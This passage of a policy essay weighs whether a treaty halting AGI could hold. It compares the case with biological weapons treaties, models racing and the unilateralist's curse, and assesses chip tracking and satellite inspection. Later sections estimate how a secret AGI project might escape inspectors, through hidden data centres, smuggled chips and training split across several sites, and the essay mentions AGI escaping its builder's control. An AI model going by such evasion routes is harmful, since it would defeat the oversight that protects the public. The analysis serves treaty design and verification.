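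It is also unclear how much of the difficulty came from disapproval. The American programme wasn't shunned, and it had government money and recruits from Harvard, MIT and Cornell, but its veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to understand the agents they worked with. A group that works on living organisms in secret has to deal with their unpredictability as well as the problems of secrecy. A treaty could impose only the problems of secrecy on a group building AGI.

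### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a rich Japanese sect with thousands of followers. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and taught that killing people could help them achieve a better rebirth. In the early 1990s, the sect ran what Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a government, but its biological attacks failed.

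In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) examined how the sect developed its weapons. Their research drew on long interviews with key members, some on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Comparing the sect's biological and chemical work, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that someone with suitable training can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

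In March 1995, the sect released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Zanders counts thirteen deaths and more than 5,500 injuries in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The police raided the sect's main sites only after this attack, so the biological programme had failed mostly because the sect lacked skill, not because of law enforcement.

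Aum's case therefore supports the analogy only if building AGI is more like growing bacteria than following a recipe. Aum was secretive and deluded, but it still managed to kill people when following a recipe was enough. Bleek also finds that the sect kept trying after repeated failures. The taboo may have kept away experts who could have helped, but it did not deter the sect itself.

### What the Soviet Union hid

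In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. The United States destroyed its stockpiles and converted the facilities over the next few years. Leitenberg writes in *Op-Ed* that Britain proposed a treaty, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971 and then helped to write. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975.

At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to build a large new programme based on genetic engineering. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes five military facilities and a network of nearly fifty other institutes and factories that worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two ministries and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The Soviet Union and then Russia violated the treaty by running the programme for nearly two decades.

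The Soviet biological weapons programme grew partly because biologists saw it as a way to bring modern genetics into the country's laboratories. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, cites an insider's claim that the programme had been so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military considered closing it. Soviet biology was also weak because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist with Western contacts, helped persuade the leadership that genetic engineering had military uses.

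This counts against the expectation that scientists will refuse forbidden work. Many of the weapons scientists Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed had medical degrees, and medicine has an unusually strong norm against doing harm. But Soviet scientists depended on the state for money, promotion and prestige, and foreigners could not disapprove of work they knew nothing about.

Soviet officials also misjudged their rival. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that, according to the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, the officials increased production of one weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. The American government had encouraged such beliefs in the late 1960s with a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes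 the historians calling this "a horrendous mistake". The Convention did not provide for routine inspections, so the Soviet Union had no reliable way to confirm that the Americans had stopped.

In 1979, an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores over part of the city and nearby villages. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By 1984, the American government was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but outsiders learned the programme's full size only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Boris Yeltsin then admitted it.

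Insiders exposed the programme, which should give supporters of an AGI treaty some encouragement. But the first of them defected fourteen years after the bioweapons treaty took effect. If a secret AGI project needed only two or three years, a whistleblower who took that long would be far too late.

### The Convention today

The accusations continue. In its *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* (2025), the U.S. State Department assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the Convention, and it raises concerns about China and Iran. Its assessment of Russia is more definite than that of the historians, who in 2012 called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" and left open the possibility that parts of an offensive programme survived.

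Members are supposed to report relevant activities each year, but the commitment is political, not legally binding, and the reports can be empty. More than 110 of the 186 members sent a report in 2024. According to the State Department, Russia regularly declares "nothing new" about its biodefence research and has never disclosed its military sites, while North Korea last reported in 1990. The department also says it has difficulty distinguishing some of Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from work that would break the treaty.

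Russia also claims that laboratories in Ukraine did military biological work. In June 2026, its defence ministry said that newly released American documents supported this claim, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). Western governments have long dismissed it as disinformation. In October, the United States complained that Russia had disclosed too little about the death of a worker at a Siberian plague research centre. Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026) describes this as a dispute over health obligations, so it is not evidence of a weapons programme. The Convention has no inspectorate to investigate either case.

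Members are still negotiating how to fix this. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members had five negotiating days left after their August meeting to agree on recommendations for a review conference in 2027. Verification was one of seven subjects on the agenda.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, cites nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for verifying a ban on advanced AI. The nuclear and chemical treaties are reasonable precedents because both have international inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, so it is better evidence of what happens without inspectors. According to the same page, a ban on AI would need real monitoring and enforcement, so its argument does not depend on the biological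 example.

The norm against biological weapons has lasted better than compliance with it. No government openly claims a right to have them, and those suspected of having them deny it. Most members probably have no programme, although this may be partly because they see little military use for one.

### How far AGI resembles a pandemic

People who set out to cause a pandemic intend to kill, and very few people want that. Most AI researchers believe their work will do good, so a norm against AGI would ask them to give up something they are proud of. This helps the critics, because disapproval has less effect on people who think they deserve praise. It also helps the supporters a little, because people who mean well may stop if someone convinces them that their work could kill everyone, while someone who wanted that result would not. Some biologists stopped working towards mirror bacteria after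 they were convinced of the danger.

Financial incentives favour the critics, because companies have raised billions of dollars to build AGI, while nobody makes a living from causing pandemics. A treaty would end most of the legal profit, but partial success would still be valuable. Aum's failed biological weapons were worthless, whereas an AI developer who falls short of AGI may still have a model that can write software or do research. Even a secret project could use that model to pay for the next attempt.

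People building AGI in secret would also have an advantage in expertise, at least at first. Someone who wants to start a pandemic has to learn skills that hardly anyone teaches, and training in civilian biology only partly prepares them. AI companies and universities have already trained thousands of people in methods that an AGI project would use. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks former weapons scientists could return to their work more easily than newcomers could learn it, even after thirty years away. At the start of a halt on AGI, a large number of AI researchers would be in a similar position to those scientists, and many would still be young.

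Her research also suggests how governments might treat those people. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments paid weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes to keep them from working for Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that this could backfire when the important knowledge was held collectively by a team, because funding the team preserved its weapons skills. A university that hired an entire frontier AI team for permitted work might similarly preserve the team's ability to build AGI. Splitting up the team would make it harder to restart AGI work, but more employers would then have to notice if its members began working together again.

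Biological work is hard to move between laboratories because living material varies and small differences in the surroundings can spoil a result. Software is much easier to move, which is one of the critics' strongest points. A stolen copy of a trained model is identical to the original and can run on suitable chips anywhere. Copying a model does not give the thief the skill to train a better one, and large training runs probably involve much tacit knowledge. But AI systems already help to build their successors, and the more of that work they can do, the more of the skill a thief would get by copying them.

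The size of the facilities favours the supporters. A biological weapons programme can be hidden in a small laboratory or behind a real vaccine factory, and an inspector who finds one may have to judge what its owners intend. A frontier AI project is harder to hide, at least while it needs so many chips, and under the MIRI draft's compute limits inspectors would rarely need to judge intent. A secret project might still be hidden among a data centre's legal customers (see Section 7).

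The critics also have a point about the Soviet case. The world survived nearly two decades of Soviet cheating on biological weapons, but that does not show that it would survive similar cheating on AGI. The Soviet programme did not cause a pandemic. Soviet leaders could keep the weapons in storage, and they had good reason to, since an epidemic might have spread to their own people. Many supporters of a halt fear that AGI could escape its builder's control as soon as it exists. If they are right, a secret AGI project could do its harm even if the builder never meant to use the system against anyone.

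On balance, the comparison favours the critics. The supporters' strongest point is that AGI needs larger facilities, which makes a project easier for inspectors to find but does little to make people unwilling to join it. The differences in motive, money and expertise all suggest that social pressure would do less to keep people from building AGI than it does to keep them from making a pandemic.

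### AI and the missing skill

AI may also weaken the barrier that the analogy relies on. If a model could supply the missing skill, a small group would need teachers and colleagues less, and Aum's failures would be a poor guide to what such a group could do.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted this in early 2024. George Mason University (2024) summarises her as arguing that new tools do not overcome the barrier because they require new expertise. She says in the interview that a novice cannot tell which of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that a machine can pass on only what someone has put into words. Models have improved greatly since then, so her point about wrong answers matters less. Her point about hands-on practice holds up better, because a user with good advice still has to carry it out.

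In 2025, leading AI companies began taking special precautions against the risk. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

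Governments and the United Nations are worried too. The State Department's 2025 report says that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work that could be applied to biological weapons. In November 2026, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) listed AI-enabled risks among the threats that efforts to strengthen the treaty must cover. On 7 December, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told members of the Convention that AI and other advances were making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

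These precautions and warnings do not measure how much AI helps an unskilled person in a laboratory. Experts have also raised false alarms before. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalls that an American commission predicted in 2008 that an attack, most likely a biological one, would occur by 2013. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes earlier predictions of mass-casualty terrorism within five or ten years. But those forecasts predate AI systems that can answer detailed questions about an experiment.

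If AI spreads the skill to carry out a biological attack, that is a reason to halt its development sooner. It also weakens the argument that isolation would keep anyone who ignored the halt from building AGI. An isolated AGI builder could get even more help from AI than an isolated biologist could, because software and machine learning require much less manual work.

### A norm that came before the profession

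The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons in war, but the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and the United States all started programmes within the next two decades. By the time the 1972 Convention banned possession as well, some governments had had weapons scientists, laboratories and budgets for decades. The usual account, that the world agreed these weapons were evil and then hardly anyone made them, is therefore too simple.

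Outside those government programmes, however, causing pandemics has never been a profession. No companies or university degrees were built around it, and no investors lost money when the Convention took effect. The norm only had to prevent such a profession from appearing, which is much easier than closing one down. AGI already has companies, shareholders, conferences and famous researchers. A treaty would have to take jobs and wealth away from people who would fight to keep them.

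The closest biological parallels to a halt on AGI are therefore the Soviet and American weapons programmes, because both existed before the Convention. The Soviet programme grew despite the Convention because the government and some leading scientists wanted it to. The US president ordered the American programme closed before the Convention existed, and keeping it closed has not depended on its scientists' consciences.

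Later events in the United States are more encouraging. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the country now has no active programme whose experts could say with authority what is feasible. Veterans retired, and no new generation replaced them. If governments closed the AGI projects and kept them closed, stigma could contribute to a similar loss of expertise by discouraging students from learning the work and experienced researchers from returning to it. The biological case gives much less reason to think stigma could close the projects in the first place.

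## Would a determined or deluded builder go ahead anyway?

If governments closed the AGI projects, the halt would last only until somebody managed to start another project. Sceptics have in mind two kinds of people who might try. A determined builder knows that others judge the work dangerous and wrong, and does it anyway. A deluded builder wrongly believes that their project is safe. Some determined builders want to cause harm and others merely accept the danger, so pressure that stops one may not stop another.

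### What would stop whom

Someone who wants mass death will not mind disapproval, and prison will hardly deter him if he expects to die with everyone else. Governments would have to keep him from getting staff, money and chips. Disapproval can still help with that, since he needs helpers and very few people share his aim. Aum Shinrikyo showed that groups with this aim exist, but they are rare.

A gambler thinks the work may end badly and goes ahead for money, power or fame. Disapproval works better on him, particularly if he wants fame, because a discovery that everyone regards as a crime brings little of it. He is weighing risks against gains, so heavy penalties and a high chance of getting caught should deter him.

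Some people would accept the risk of building AGI for everyone's sake. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) calls never developing superintelligence "a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk". The writer thinks that AI progress now depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long period of little funding or interest. The writer accepts that the risk exists, so this is not a delusion, but disagrees with supporters of a halt about how much risk the benefits justify. Contempt might not deter such a person much, though a law still could.

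Builders who believe their own projects are safe can dismiss disapproval as coming from people who don't understand their methods, and they may not fear punishment if they expect the finished system to prove them right. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, argues that everyone could gain from slowing AI together, but concedes that its case weakens if developers believe they can control advanced AI. These believers are the main difficulty for a halt on AGI because there are many of them, they are often very able, and they can recruit other well-meaning people without lying about their aims.

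Nobody can tell beforehand which believers are deluded. Amodei has said he believes the technology can be made safe, and he may be right. The leaders of AI companies have also warned of the danger themselves, and the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that they were doing so before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

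Some builders ask for restraint while they build, including the company leaders who backed a slower pace in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that by late November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wanted companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. People who hold such views might welcome a treaty that also bound their rivals.

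### Fear of a worse builder

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two developers who would both suffer if either lost control of AGI. Suppose a developer thinks his own system would stay under control with probability s, and his rival's with probability r. The prize for finishing first is worth V, building costs I, and a disaster costs each developer D. If the rival finishes first, the developer wins nothing and still faces the rival's risk of disaster. For him, the advantage of going first is

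sV − I + D(s − r)

If he thinks both projects are equally safe, s − r is zero and the size of the disaster, D, doesn't affect his decision. If he thinks his own is safer, the last term, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is positive and grows with D. Suppose V is 500, I is 100 and D is 5,000, and the developer rates his own safety at 90% and his rival's at 70%. Going first is worth 1,350 more to him than waiting. If new evidence doubles D, the advantage rises to 2,350, so a campaign that convinces him a disaster would be worse also gives him more reason to hurry.

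This result depends on the developer having a rival. If a halt succeeded, there would be no rival, and the developer would be choosing between building AGI and a world in which nobody builds it. Building would be worth sV − I − (1 − s)D, which is −150 with the same numbers. It falls to −650 if the harm from a disaster doubles, so the same warning now gives the developer more reason to stop. Tan cites a related model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can be stable if the loss from a disaster would exceed the first mover's gain and the parties choose before the race begins.

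For a halt to hold, potential builders therefore have to believe that nobody else is building. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb. He vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. A false rumour of a secret AGI project could likewise lead someone to start building.

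Someone certain of his own safety would go ahead even without a rival, as long as the prize exceeded the cost. Only the prospect of a personal loss would change his mind. Tan suggests making developers post money in advance, which they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. Prison and disgrace are also personal losses. The total loss would have to be very large, however, since the developer in the example would need to lose more than 1,350 before waiting looked better. He would also have to expect to be caught before he finished.

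*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI researchers, imagines a national leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It says even that leader would probably not defy a coalition of major powers ready to use force. So deterrence, unlike moral persuasion, can work on someone who rejects the reason for the ban.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues describe a problem, the unilateralist's curse, that can arise without a race, greed or bias. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everybody. They all want the common good, and each independently estimates whether the action would serve it. If the action is harmful, most of them will probably see that, but the person who overrates it most may go ahead and so decide for everyone. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia.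 A landowner named Thomas Austin released some, thinking a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of that error, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harmful action for a good one. With only four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

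If each of n parties able to build AGI independently goes ahead with probability p, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Able parties | Chance that each goes ahead | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |

Pressure can lower both numbers. When suppliers and skilled people refuse to help, fewer parties can build AGI (Section 7 covers what a secret builder would need). Disapproval and the threat of punishment make an able party less likely to try. Cutting each number to a tenth brings the 63% down to 1%.

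Nobody knows the true values. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. That count is old, and most of those programmes probably had no chance of reaching AGI, so it is better evidence of how many people were willing to try than of how many could succeed.

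The formula also treats everyone as equally likely to go ahead. Suppose one party in a hundred has a 50% chance of going ahead and the other 99 have a 0.1% chance each. The chance that at least one does is about 55%. Persuading all 99 never to try would lower that only to 50%. This is a serious problem for a halt that relies on disapproval, which tends to work best on people who were already reluctant.

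Small risks also add up over time. If the chance that somebody goes ahead is 1% a year, it is about 5% over five years and 26% over thirty. To keep the thirty-year risk at 5%, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 0.17%. These are the chances of an attempt, though, and inspectors might stop some attempts.

### When people make the same choice

The formula assumes that each party decides independently, but AI developers do not, because they read the same papers, know one another and react to the same news. A shared norm can make them all more cautious at once, just as shared enthusiasm can make them all bolder.

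Suppose that 100 parties each have a 0.1% chance of going ahead in most years. In one year out of ten, after a technical breakthrough or a rumour about a rival, each party's chance jumps to about 9%. Each party's average chance is then 1% a year, and the chance that at least one goes ahead in a random year is about 19%. If each party instead had an independent 1% chance every year, that figure would be 63%. Choices that move together therefore make a halt safer on average, but in the bad year somebody almost certainly goes ahead. Governments could learn little from several quiet years about what would happen in a bad one.

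AI researchers' average opinion may also be wrong if they learned from the same teachers and hold shares in the same few companies. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, errors are random, so the group's average is usually a good guide even when its most optimistic member is not. A commenter on the blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which most people take their view of a subject from one guru. Their agreement is worth little more than the guru's own opinion. Shared influences are a reason to discount the industry's confidence and, equally, agreement among campaigners who have all read the same book.

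### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to offset the group's tendency to act too often. People could share their evidence before deciding. They could also discount their own optimism, as a sensible bidder does at an auction, knowing that the winner has usually overestimated the prize. Or they could keep their opinion and let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might decide by law, by a vote, or by each person's honest guess at how a vote would go.

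In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. A treaty would likewise give AI researchers a decision to defer to, so they would not have to guess what their colleagues thought.

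The obvious criticism is that much progress came from people who refused to conform. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that fear, loyalty and punishment already hold such people back. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the criticism that history may remember the successes better than the failures, and that science now rewards originality.

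Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, offers a better way to decide when conformity matters. A chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the danger. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three groups. Semmelweis's colleagues could have corrected him if he had been wrong, but people might not get the chance to correct a mistake with AGI.

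Deciding who belongs to the group is harder. A vote among those able to build AGI would leave out everyone who thought it a bad idea and never acquired the ability. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this bias. The polls in Section 4 suggest that the public might vote against the builders, but AI researchers might not. The choice of group also matters for whistleblowers, because an engineer in a secret AGI project would keep quiet if she deferred to her colleagues but report them if she deferred to the treaty.

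The model also assumes that the value of an action is the same no matter who takes it. A believer who thinks his own AGI would be safe and his rival's would not rejects that assumption, so he can agree that others should defer and still make an exception for himself.

### Does pressure leave the reckless in charge?

Careful builders are the most likely to defer to social pressure. If they withdraw and the others carry on, that pressure could leave AGI to the people who worry least about it.

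In autumn 2026, Alexander made a version of this objection to what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness"), the view that safety-minded companies should stop and their employees should quit, whatever rivals do. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. He argues that careful companies would then need to be in the lead so that they could use their remaining time to make AI safe, and they can't do that if they have stopped. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments.

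The programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that any group convinced of its own goodness can use the same reasoning. He thinks Alexander's plan, though far more thoughtful in tone, amounts in practice to the cruder nationalist case for racing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a company could pause on condition that others follow, and resume if they do not. During the pause, its staff would work on safety and products, so the company would keep its careful people. Irving admits that companies find such conditional promises difficult because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

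A treaty avoids much of this problem because it stops careful and careless companies at the same time. The problem remains for secret projects, which would attract people willing to break the law. The usual reply is that these projects would have fewer people and less money, so they would move more slowly.

Whether that reply succeeds depends on how much losing careful staff lowers a project's chance of finishing. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of finishing and, if it does, a 50% chance of losing control of its AGI, for an overall risk of 20%. Pressure then drives out the careful staff, and the chance of losing control if it finishes rises to 90%. The overall risk falls to 9% if the remaining team has a 10% chance of finishing, but rises to 27% if it has a 30% chance.

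The effect of selection therefore depends mostly on how much safer a careful team would be. If even the best company would lose control nine times in ten, selection adds little danger, since a reckless team could hardly do worse. But if care reduces the danger to 5% and a reckless team's danger is 50%, the departures would have to cut the reckless team's chance of finishing by nine-tenths just to keep the overall danger from rising. Mowshowitz thinks reasonable forms of SURA would probably help even if no global pause followed, but he is unsure how likely careful companies are to succeed.

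It would also help to know how quickly projects replace the people who leave, whether AI systems can do their work, and whether careful employees change anything by staying. According to the New York Times report described in Section 4, OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings, which suggests that at least some careful employees change nothing by staying.

### "Someone will build it anyway"

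People use this sentence as a prediction, as an excuse for taking part and as a reason against any ban.

The prediction that someone will go ahead anyway needs a date. If the risk is 1% a year, there is a 74% chance that nobody will go ahead for thirty years. A halt that failed after forty years would make the prediction true, but it might still have given researchers enough time to make AGI safe. Believing the prediction can also help make it true, because someone who expects a reckless rival has a reason to start first. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with wolajacy's objection that a pause would cause an AI winter. If restarting AI development would be that difficult, a lone builder would find it difficult too.

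Economists call "if I don't do it, someone else will" the replacement excuse. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir tested in experiments whether people use it to justify selfish choices. Their results are consistent with a clear social norm limiting its effect. In a 2017 version of the paper, they made the stronger claim that people did not use the excuse when a norm condemned the selfish act. In a study of consumers, Danzer and Holzmann found that such excuses also change how common and acceptable people think selfish behaviour is. A treaty might weaken the excuse by making the norm clear, although AI researchers have far more to gain from using the excuse than participants in an experiment do.

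Even if someone else would build AGI anyway, that does not by itself excuse building it. The excuse works only if the replacement would build the same thing just as soon and just as dangerously, which is unlikely because skilled AI researchers are scarce. Many people would reject the excuse even then, since a hired killer is still guilty if his client could have hired someone else. A builder who says his AGI would be safer than the replacement's is making a different argument. That argument needs evidence from someone other than himself, because two companies can each claim to be the safer one and at least one of them must be wrong.

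The claim that someone would build AGI anyway is not enough to reject a ban, because it leaves out what would happen without one. Laws against murder are worth having even though people break them. Breaking a ban on AGI could be far worse, since the first violation might kill everyone, but without a ban, many companies could keep trying to build AGI openly, with more money and better staff than a lawbreaker would have. A critic of the ban has to show either that a lawbreaker's AGI would be dangerous enough to outweigh the benefit of the delay, or that the delay would sacrifice too many medical and economic benefits.

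## Could a secret project succeed before it was found?

A secret project that broke the halt would succeed only if it produced a working system before inspectors found it. Until then it would need chips, electricity, money and skilled people, and inspectors could look for each of these.

### What a frontier project needs

At the end of 2025, xAI had computing power equal to roughly 660,000 H100s, according to *Chip smuggling*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That many H100s would cost about $20 billion at 2025 prices. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. At that rate, xAI's total would draw around 660 megawatts, as much as several hundred thousand American homes. Newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt, so the real cost and power draw are probably somewhat lower.

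A secret project could manage with fewer chips than a company, which also needs them to serve customers. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s would take 11.7 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold above which the MIRI draft bans training. At that rate, repeating DeepSeek-V3's training would take about five weeks. But DeepSeek-V3 is far from AGI, and nobody knows how much compute AGI would take. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments before the final training run.

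The number of people needed is easier to estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement listed 470 contributors, and the DeepSeek-V3 paper had 199 authors. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and report a common belief that only a few hundred of them are critical. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a very large computing budget. Governments could keep track of a group that small, but a government that wanted to cheat could also hire a useful share of it.

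### Why inspectors would start with chips

Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but chips are physical objects. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that this makes computing power easier to detect, withhold and measure than the other things AI development needs.

Very few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Scher (2025) guesses in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make the key processors for most AI chips. China has a growing supply chain of its own, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too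 large and complex.

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member states could sell chips to one another fairly freely, but the United States and China would both have to approve any transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between members, because a country could build up its factories and then leave the treaty.

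Export controls show how much smugglers can get past a weaker system. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, yet Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about 3% of the world's stock. China had little reason to help enforce an American rule, whereas under a treaty it would have promised to declare these chips. American inspectors would want to find out early on whether it had declared all of them.

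### Finding the chips that already exist

The MIRI draft first requires each government to register every cluster of more than sixteen H100-equivalents. The register lists each cluster's location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and the government must update it every 90 days. The government must also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and can destroy broken ones only under supervision. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters may have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely.

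The treaty text allows 120 days for all this, but the timeline projected in an appendix is longer. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Clusters close to the limit of sixteen H100s would take until the second year.

Sales records can help identify chips missing from the register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips could provide more computing power than xAI had at the end of 2025, so records alone cannot rule out a secret frontier-scale project. But the missing chips probably have many owners, and someone would have to gather enough of them unnoticed.

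Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, which in a modern AI data centre usually sits around the building or on its roof. The type and number of cooling units show roughly how much power the site uses. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment at smaller sites looks much like that of a hospital or supermarket.

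Inspectors could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them. That figure comes from one small public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would go unnoticed, although they think 100,000 would be hard to hide.

This gap is serious because, by MIRI's figures, 10,000 H100s would cross the draft's limit on training in 1.2 days and could complete a run a hundred times larger in about four months. If dangerous AI comes to need much less compute, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, while inspectors keep control of declared and new chips.

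*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training a single model across several sites, so the size of any one building reveals less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the same problem. It suggests combining satellite images with suppliers' records and visits to suspect sites, and checking declared data centres for hidden rooms.

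The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China that would let AI advance under joint supervision. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group expects the two countries to find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the plan, report that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres whose owners could declare them.

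The group gives a precise figure, but its follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, says that members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain. A commenter quotes the estimate behind the figure, which is that if China began preparing a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The commenter puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than twice what xAI had at the end of 2025, because the plan assumes that the world will have far more chips by the time the deal begins. One percent of today's stock would be about 200,000 chips, so an earlier treaty would leave fewer chips to hide.

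### Watching the declared sites

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are doing. The table gives rough judgments of how ready the main methods are, based mostly on the two MIRI reports.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, seals and cameras | Whether declared chips are still in place | Ready now |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train one model together | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
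| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether the owner described the work truthfully | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
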